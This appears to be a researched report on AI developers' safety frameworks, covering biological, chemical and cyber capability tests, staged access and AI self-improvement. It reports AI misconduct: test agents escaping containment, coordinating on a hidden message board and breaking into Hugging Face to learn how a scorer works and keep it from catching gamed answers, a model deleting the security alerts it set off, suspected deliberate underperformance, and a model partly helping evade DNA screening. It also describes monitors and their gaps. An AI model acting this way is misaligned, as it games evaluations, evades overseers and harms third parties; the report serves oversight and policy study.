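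OpenAI changes its safeguards at each stage because the model's access changes. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's training to keep it from causing harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Staff then begin using the model for real work, which gives it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before a public release, it tests more widely, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the warnings monitors raised during internal use.

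An incident on 20 September shows how a safety case can fail. The claim that a model in training had no open route to the internet proved wrong when the model used a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the response was slow, and the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it.

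OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It also built a central control that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system now also stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This may be more useful than the central control, which would have saved little time in September if staff had still taken two hours to give the order.

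## Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI applied their stronger safeguards to biology first, in May and July 2025 respectively, and both did so as a precaution. They have since gathered much more evidence, but most of it comes from written questions and planning exercises, because no developer can test whether a model would help someone make an actual biological weapon.

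Making a biological or chemical weapon takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the attempt. A model could shorten the research, as GPT-4 did for its testers in 2023. It could also work out why a step failed or supply tacit knowledge, the practical skills that specialists learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. OpenAI regards these laboratory skills as a bottleneck and focuses many of its tests on them.

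A model cannot supply materials, equipment or practical skill. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that chemists who used the model to plan attacks on paper still faced untested physics and problems of scale that it could not solve.

### Help for novices and help for experts

Anthropic and OpenAI both set one threshold for helping people with little training and a higher one for helping experts create something new. The table draws on Anthropic's June 2026 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

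| Developer | Help for people with basic training | Help for experts seeking something new |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" | Critical: it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1: it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: it could replace the rare specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon |

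Google DeepMind's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels for CBRN weapons separate severe harm from significant harm.

Helping someone produce a known agent and helping them develop a new weapon call for different tests. Experts already know how to produce known agents, so they can write questions with right answers and score a model's responses. Help with a weapon that does not exist yet cannot be scored this way, because nobody knows the right answers.

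### The precautionary ratings of 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It also used expert red teaming and several sets of biology questions. According to Anthropic's *System card* for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at Level 2.

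OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI repeated that wording for GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI has since extended the precaution to smaller models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

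### What the written tests measure

OpenAI used four written tests to assess GPT-6 Astra against the High threshold in September 2026. The hardest for experts is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. Test-takers earn credit for a question only if they select every true statement and no false ones. When 36 virologists took the test, they averaged 22.1%.

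For three of the tests, OpenAI set its indicative threshold at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the fourth, on tacit knowledge, it used the score someone would get by giving the most common expert answer to each question.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
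| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Refusals can hide an ability, so OpenAI also gives a score that counts them as correct. Astra refused so many of the tacit knowledge questions that this adjustment moves its score from well below the threshold to well above it. Its real ability could be anywhere between the two scores.

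With the adjustment, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI kept the precautionary High rating. Astra missed the threshold for published procedures, but those questions contain glaring errors. The comparison groups were also small, with 19 scientists for the published procedures and 12 for the unpublished ones. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because they may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

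OpenAI's rating also covers chemistry, but the company concentrates on biology because it considers biological threats more severe, and it uses the biology results as indicators for both. This approach could miss chemical risks. Anthropic ran separate chemistry exercises on Mythos 5, and its chemical red teamers rated the model's help higher than the typical biologist did.

### From written answers to laboratory work

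A person can know why an experiment failed and still be unable to do it properly. If the gap between knowledge and practical skill is wide, a high score on the VCT is weak evidence of whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory. Researchers published two trials relevant to this question in February 2026, one done at a computer and one in a laboratory.

In the computer-based trial, novices answered difficult biology questions with or without access to AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, slightly above the average virologists had reached, while novices without it scored 5.1%.

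The one exception was a test of long-form virology tasks, on which novices without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. The models helped most on questions with a definite answer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, then gave them harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers found no benefit on their main measure, but with so few people finishing, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

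AI most clearly appeared to help with cell culture, the growing of living cells in dishes. In this task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group tended to need less time and fewer attempts. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or may have more than doubled a novice's chances.

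Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers suggested that some skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next.

The developers accept much of this objection. OpenAI says laboratory studies may eventually change its High rating. Anthropic gives less weight to high scores because it has seen AI do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, most clearly in software engineering. Both companies keep their safeguards in the meantime.

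They can also point to limits in the laboratory trial. It tested models from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model would need a photograph of a failed experiment to diagnose what went wrong. People with more practice using AI might have got more out of the same models. The trial also involved only novices, whereas Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more expertise.

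The objection therefore holds up well for novices using the models of 2025, the case that the first precautionary ratings concerned. The trial gives little reason to think that those models had crossed the threshold. It offers much less reassurance about a trained biologist using a model from late 2026.

### One model released in two forms

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that detect requests about high-risk biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Claude Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards and is available only to vetted partners, at first those defending critical software. Anthropic was also setting up a programme to give selected biologists access.

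Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, as it had with earlier models. It was less clear whether the model had reached CB-2, and the company ran three exercises with people to help decide.

- Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned catastrophic biological attacks on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps and the least in acquisition and production. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.
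- Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked separately on plans involving new chemical agents. Those with the model mostly reported moderate uplift, and Anthropic judged that they had gained significantly over the other three.
- Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without one beat all three specialist pairs.

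Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest piece of evidence for CB-2, since the model seemed to make up for missing specialist knowledge. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, every pair had the model, so the time saved wasn't measured, and the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without the model. The chemistry trial had a comparison group, but it contained only three people, so one unusually strong or weak chemist could have changed the result.

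The company also compared Mythos 5 with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The people had two to three hours to study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the results for other sequences and design better ones. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5 on average beat at least three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction, and one of its designs beat the best human's.

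Anthropic concluded that the model was near CB-2 but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

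Anthropic added the new biology classifiers to Fable 5 without waiting for it to cross the threshold, because it thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The classifiers do not protect against someone who steals the model. Anthropic wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

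### Testing for OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI tests for Critical capability by asking models to predict the results of real biology experiments. The tests require skills that a designer of new pathogens would need, but they don't involve making a weapon. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it kept one older test and added three that use unpublished data, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

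| What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain viral proteins allow entry into animal cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear as viruses that infect bacteria evolve | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

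Astra fell short of all four thresholds, most of them by a wide margin. On the gene-therapy test, it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set those for the three new tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Anthropic's models could appear much closer to danger than OpenAI's partly because the two companies use different thresholds. Anthropic uses a similar gene-therapy test from the same supplier, Dyno Therapeutics, and considers a result notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available program for analysing proteins. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has done so. ESM-2 scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version, so Astra would easily have passed a threshold of that kind. The tests also differ in other ways, including how much data the model receives.

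OpenAI retired two older tests at the same time because of faults in their design. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions inferred that only one would, from a setting on the test computer that contained the phrase "single_true". In the other, a second AI model scored the designs, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

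In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry, but not Critical. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model's scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose a little overall on the Critical-level tests. He doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because he worried that it might be underperforming on purpose.

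OpenAI also tried some new kinds of test, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). One tests whether the model can predict if experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another tests whether it can invent new methods in computational biology, with separate grades for accuracy and originality.

A third test, by Sequitur Research, examined whether the model could do the laboratory work itself. The model was given a simulated, well-equipped laboratory and asked to carry out genetic work on harmless organisms that would take several weeks. It had to operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from its own mistakes, with no human guidance once it had started. If models could do this reliably in real automated laboratories, a novice's lack of practical skill would be much less of an obstacle. OpenAI has not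 yet decided what result would be worrying.

OpenAI also invited two leading pandemic scientists to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would suggest new biological threats. They found "weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation", much as Anthropic's reviewers had with Mythos 5. However, OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. The Critical threshold mainly concerns help for experts, who would push the model much harder.

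### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested the model independently. It received access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's launch. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

The testers compared several versions of the same model. Some had all the safeguards customers would encounter. Others had the external biology classifiers switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. One unreleased version had neither kind of protection. SecureBio gave them written tests and longer tasks using software tools, measured how often they refused dangerous and harmless requests, and had virologists question them by hand.

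SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in ability and no distinct jump. With the classifiers off, the model scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It also improved slightly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. These scores leave out the questions the model refused, so they don't measure how much help an ordinary user could get.

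Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. The most important finding came from a SecureBio test of whether a model will help someone evade that screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, even with the classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although a user might have been able to apply the same advice to the dangerous one.

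OpenAI responded with an updated version that refused every request on that test with the classifiers off. The classifiers had blocked all the requests throughout, so the weakness would not have affected most customers. It would have mattered if someone had found a way around the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. The retest shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had reported, but it does not show how the model would respond to other kinds of requests.

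### Why some developers set nuclear and radiological risks apart

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list because of the need for classified information. This reason is weaker for radiological weapons, such as a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Building one requires much less secret knowledge than building a nuclear weapon, and the main obstacle is getting the material. A dirty bomb would also usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion, so it might not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

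Anthropic has narrowed its list too. In its card for Claude Opus 4, it assessed all four kinds of weapon under one heading, though the threat models it described focused on biology. The thresholds it applied to Mythos 5 cover only chemical and biological weapons.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon still list all four types of weapon. A single CBRN category matches the EU and California rules more closely, but it doesn't help a company test for nuclear risks any better, and it can obscure the fact that little of the evidence concerns anything except biology.

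## Cyberattacks

A developer can test hacking ability much more directly than help with biological weapons, because it can give a model a copy of a real web browser and see whether the model breaks in, but it can't let anyone make a pathogen to find out whether the model helped. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical rating in any category, based on this kind of evidence. Such tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from its systems and attacked another company.

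### Abilities that attackers and defenders share

Many attacks start with a flaw in software. An exploit is a working way to use that flaw, for example to steal data or take control of a computer. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no days to fix.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The attackers had to find advanced flaws worth exploiting, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to repeat it on a large scale or avoid discovery. A model may have only some of these skills. For example, it might find many flaws that crash a program but be unable to use any of them to break in.

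Defenders need most of the same skills as attackers. A company that wants to secure its network has to search for flaws as an attacker would, and it may build a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. The main difference is that the defender has permission, which a model often can't verify.

Defenders benefit most when models are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In July 2026, OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 had this balance of skills, but warned that defenders' opportunity might shrink as models got better at attacking.

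### What counts as High or Critical

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems (those with extra defences) and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Roughly, a High model could help a criminal gang attack many more companies than its members could manage alone, while a Critical model could get into systems that had kept such gangs out.

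Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one Critical Capability Level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it gives people enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's Critical level focuses instead on what the model can do by itself.

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent threshold, but the company has restricted models because of their hacking ability anyway.

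### How OpenAI's ratings rose in nine months

The table shows the evidence that mattered most for four of OpenAI's ratings.

| Model | Date | Rating | Main results | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Below High | Completed 6 of 9 simulated network attacks | Fell short of the thresholds |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, as a precaution | Completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks; exploited 90% of a set of web flaws | First model to pass all three High tests |
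| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | Solved 96.7% of hacking puzzles | Produced no complete exploit for real, hardened software |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Did so with no expert guidance |

OpenAI used three tests for the first two models. In capture-the-flag puzzles, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench measures how consistently a model can exploit real flaws in web applications, and OpenAI's Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

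Scores on the puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. GPT-5.2 did well on them in December but stayed below the threshold, and it scored 11 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of being High.

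Eight weeks later, OpenAI could no longer rule out a High rating for its newest model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that it was the first model to pass all three tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, an intermediate model, had completed only 8 of the 15 simulated attacks, and OpenAI had judged it not consistent enough to be rated High. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored only three points higher on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency (90% compared with 87%), and no higher on the puzzles. The two models are therefore closer in ability than their different ratings suggest.

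OpenAI warned that a model could pass all three tests and still not reach the High capability level. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack and respond, and they contained less clutter than a real network. In evaluations by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 72% of the challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, slightly fewer than GPT-5.2-Codex. It solved none of the longer attack scenarios.

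OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

In two of the simulated networks in February's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex found an unintended route through a logging service that exposed secrets. In one of them, it deleted the security alerts it had set off and then finished the task. OpenAI fixed the service and treated the episode as a sign of skill. The episode looks more important in hindsight because the model also showed that it would use weaknesses in the test setup when the intended route was difficult.

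By July, even OpenAI's harder set of 63 cybersecurity puzzles was too easy. OpenAI had chosen puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly all of them. To decide whether Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company had it search widely used, hardened software for flaws, in some cases for several days. Sol found credible flaws and got part of the way to exploiting some of them, but never produced a complete working exploit. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort.

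The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, set Sol a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if given access and told to attack, which is a serious ability but well short of Critical.

### The attack on Hugging Face

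In its system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. By then, Sol and a more capable research prototype were already taking part in an attack that OpenAI had not noticed.

The two models were working on ExploitGym, a public test with 869 challenges in which a model has to turn known flaws into working exploits. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity when customers use its models. The test gave the models no direct access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that they exploited a zero-day in another company's software on OpenAI's network, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face.

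At OpenAI's request, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the events of 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had turned a file-sharing system into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages on it, and that around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

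OpenAI at first thought that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the challenges as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting such answers. Much of this behaviour seems to have occurred because the tasks were hard. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the hardest 22%, and the test's designers had suspected that a few might be impossible.

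OpenAI took a long time to realise that it was responsible for the break-in. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether it had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and OpenAI found evidence against its own agents a day later. It deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

The attack does not prove that OpenAI should have rated Sol Critical, because the prototype led the effort, the agents had far more computing time than customers can buy, and hundreds of them shared what they learned. OpenAI still rated Sol High a month later. But a rating based on tests is only a lower bound on ability, and within days of the card's publication the models did something that the tests had not shown. OpenAI acknowledged that the attack confirmed in the real world what tests had suggested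 about models' ability to sustain long operations.

### When the developer's own tests are the danger

Until July, OpenAI's published cyber safeguards mainly addressed misuse by customers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often did risky security work to prove their identity. These measures do not help when there is no malicious customer, and developers deliberately turn some of them off when testing a model's full ability.

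OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using for customers and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. This is encouraging for the public product but offers little reassurance about future tests, because OpenAI may need to switch those safeguards off again. The barriers around the test would then have to contain a model that is trying to get through them, which they failed to do in July.

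Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. According to OpenAI, the new rules require stronger sandboxes and a network in which breaching one barrier is not enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also began continually testing the security of these barriers by using its own models to attack them.

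Before the attack, the company had focused its monitoring on its staff's coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every test that involved tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the work if they can't.

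This is much faster than the week OpenAI took to discover the July attack. It might still be too slow, because once one agent had found a way to take data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. Staff can also miss the target, as they did on 20 September, when they were slow to stop the smaller escape described earlier even though the monitoring had caught it quickly.

OpenAI expanded its threat model for Astra to cover harmful action by the model that nobody authorised, as well as malicious use by people, since either could cause severe harm. The risk of unauthorised action exists from the start of development, so checks at release can't address all of it. OpenAI requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them, and restricts that use at first.

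### The August pause and the Critical rating

OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, then announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It said Astra had played no part in the attack. Besides pausing work on the model that did not meet its stricter security rules, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra.

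Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release of Astra. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was erring on the side of caution. Constantin (2026) was less impressed in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, pointing out that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks.

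Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws in a browser component, but the result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and discovered two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in the process.

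Other tests showed a similar jump. Astra solved 99.2% of problems that involve working out how a program works without seeing its source code, while Sol solved 68.7%. On a new test using software like that in OpenAI's systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

The strongest evidence came from two longer trials on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. The trials therefore tested what the model can do without a skilled partner, although most people who use AI for this kind of research work alongside it.

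Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the companies responsible and did not name the products.

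Irregular's results were slightly less alarming. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. However, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once.

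Whether Astra met the Critical threshold therefore depends partly on what "hardened" and "many" mean. OpenAI had shown that Astra could succeed completely against two hardened products, and had to infer that it could do the same to many others. The inference is reasonable, since the two products are very different and each took less than two days. On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it was unsure of that model's capabilities, but it had positive evidence for Astra's rating.

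### Restricted access to Astra and Mythos

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with several levels of access. Ordinary customers get a model that refuses most requests for exploits, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get one that refuses more. Vetted defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes some of these limits. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue later.

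The levels greatly affect what people can do with the same model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required building an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue does not remove every limit, and on a separate set of more varied cyber requests Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

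The limits also hinder some defenders outside the programme. OpenAI conceded that they would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Small organisations may be affected most if they have no security staff to apply for access.

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons five months earlier. In April 2026, it announced that it would give only a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it feared what others might do with the model's hacking skills. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to restrict a new model this way, and reports that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners.

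The restriction on Mythos Preview was simpler and stronger than the one on Astra. People outside the group could not use the model at all, so Anthropic did not have to rely on refusals and classifiers to stop them. However, this also meant the public could not use the model for anything unrelated to hacking.

In June, Anthropic gave vetted partners Claude Mythos 5 and everyone else Claude Fable 5, the same model with safeguards. This moved Anthropic closer to the approach OpenAI would take with Astra. When Fable 5's classifiers catch a request, an older model answers it, so a user whose harmless question triggers the classifiers usually still gets an answer.

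Anthropic made these decisions without a formal cyber threshold. A company can evidently be strict without one, but outsiders then can't know from a stated threshold how capable the next model must be for the company to treat it as strictly.

### Was two days too soon?

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, the highest level on its scale. But the company had been treating the model as possibly Critical since 7 August, so it had almost four weeks to strengthen safeguards, in addition to the work it had begun after the July attack.

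Four weeks is still a short time to test for a new kind of risk. The UK AI Security Institute did not have time to finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra when it works as an agent, though OpenAI relies on such monitoring to catch unauthorised actions.

OpenAI argues that Astra's safeguards and levels of access reduce the risk enough. For misuse by ordinary customers, the evidence supporting this claim is fairly good. Four outside companies, which had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would have, looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated searches found some new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits. The company took measures against them and was still testing those measures when it published the system card.

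The safeguards are weaker in other situations. A criminal who takes over a vetted defender's account would get much more help, so OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security. The monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the work.

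OpenAI also reported that Astra was much less likely than Sol to attack surrounding systems in a test modelled on the July attack. That makes an accidental repeat less likely, but outsiders cannot infer from it how Astra would behave in situations OpenAI did not think to test.

The reply therefore answers the complaint about two days and shows that access to Astra is much less dangerous with the safeguards than without them. OpenAI judged that the remaining risk was small enough, but the reply does not establish this.

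Even perfect safeguards on Astra would not stop attacks that used other developers' models. In February, when OpenAI first treated a model as High, it predicted that powerful hacking abilities would spread rapidly and that helping defenders would become centrally important. A criminal could do a lot of damage with a model well short of Critical. Judging by the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Sol, a downloaded model about as capable as Sol, with nobody monitoring its use, could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them.

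## AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI's third tracked category is AI self-improvement, which could be dangerous even without an attacker. If models do more and more of the work of building better models, AI may improve faster than people can test it, secure it or pass laws about it.

Developers improve models by thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A model that takes over some of this work lets the same researchers try more in a month, so the next model arrives sooner or is better. That model can then take over more of the research, and the cycle repeats. Safety testers and governments keep working at roughly their old pace, which leaves them less time for each model.

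The argument can fail at several points. Writing code faster won't help much if researchers are waiting for computing power or for a long training run to finish. AI could also speed up safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated researchers could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. The company added that these benefits do not make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing for its own sake. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although its own framework treats that ability as a possible source of severe harm.

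Much depends on whether the speed-up compounds. Suppose a new generation of model normally takes 20 weeks to develop. If AI tools cut that by four weeks and bring no further savings, every later generation takes 16. If each generation instead cuts a fifth off the time needed for the next, development times fall to 16 weeks, then about 13, then about 10. "Recursive self-improvement" usually refers to this second pattern.

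### From launch strategy to a measured ability

In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI used "acceleration" to mean competitive racing, which its forecasters thought a later or quieter launch would reduce. A developer could also use AI to speed up its own research, even without competitors. If it did this with a model it never released, changing the launch would not prevent it.

By December 2023 OpenAI was rating models' ability to do AI research. This was part of its model autonomy category, which also covered a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. In 2025 OpenAI gave AI research its own category. The table paraphrases the main thresholds.

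| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 (part of model autonomy) | High: does new, open-ended machine-learning work in a real company codebase, as a significant step towards self-improvement | Critical: does AI research fully autonomously |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
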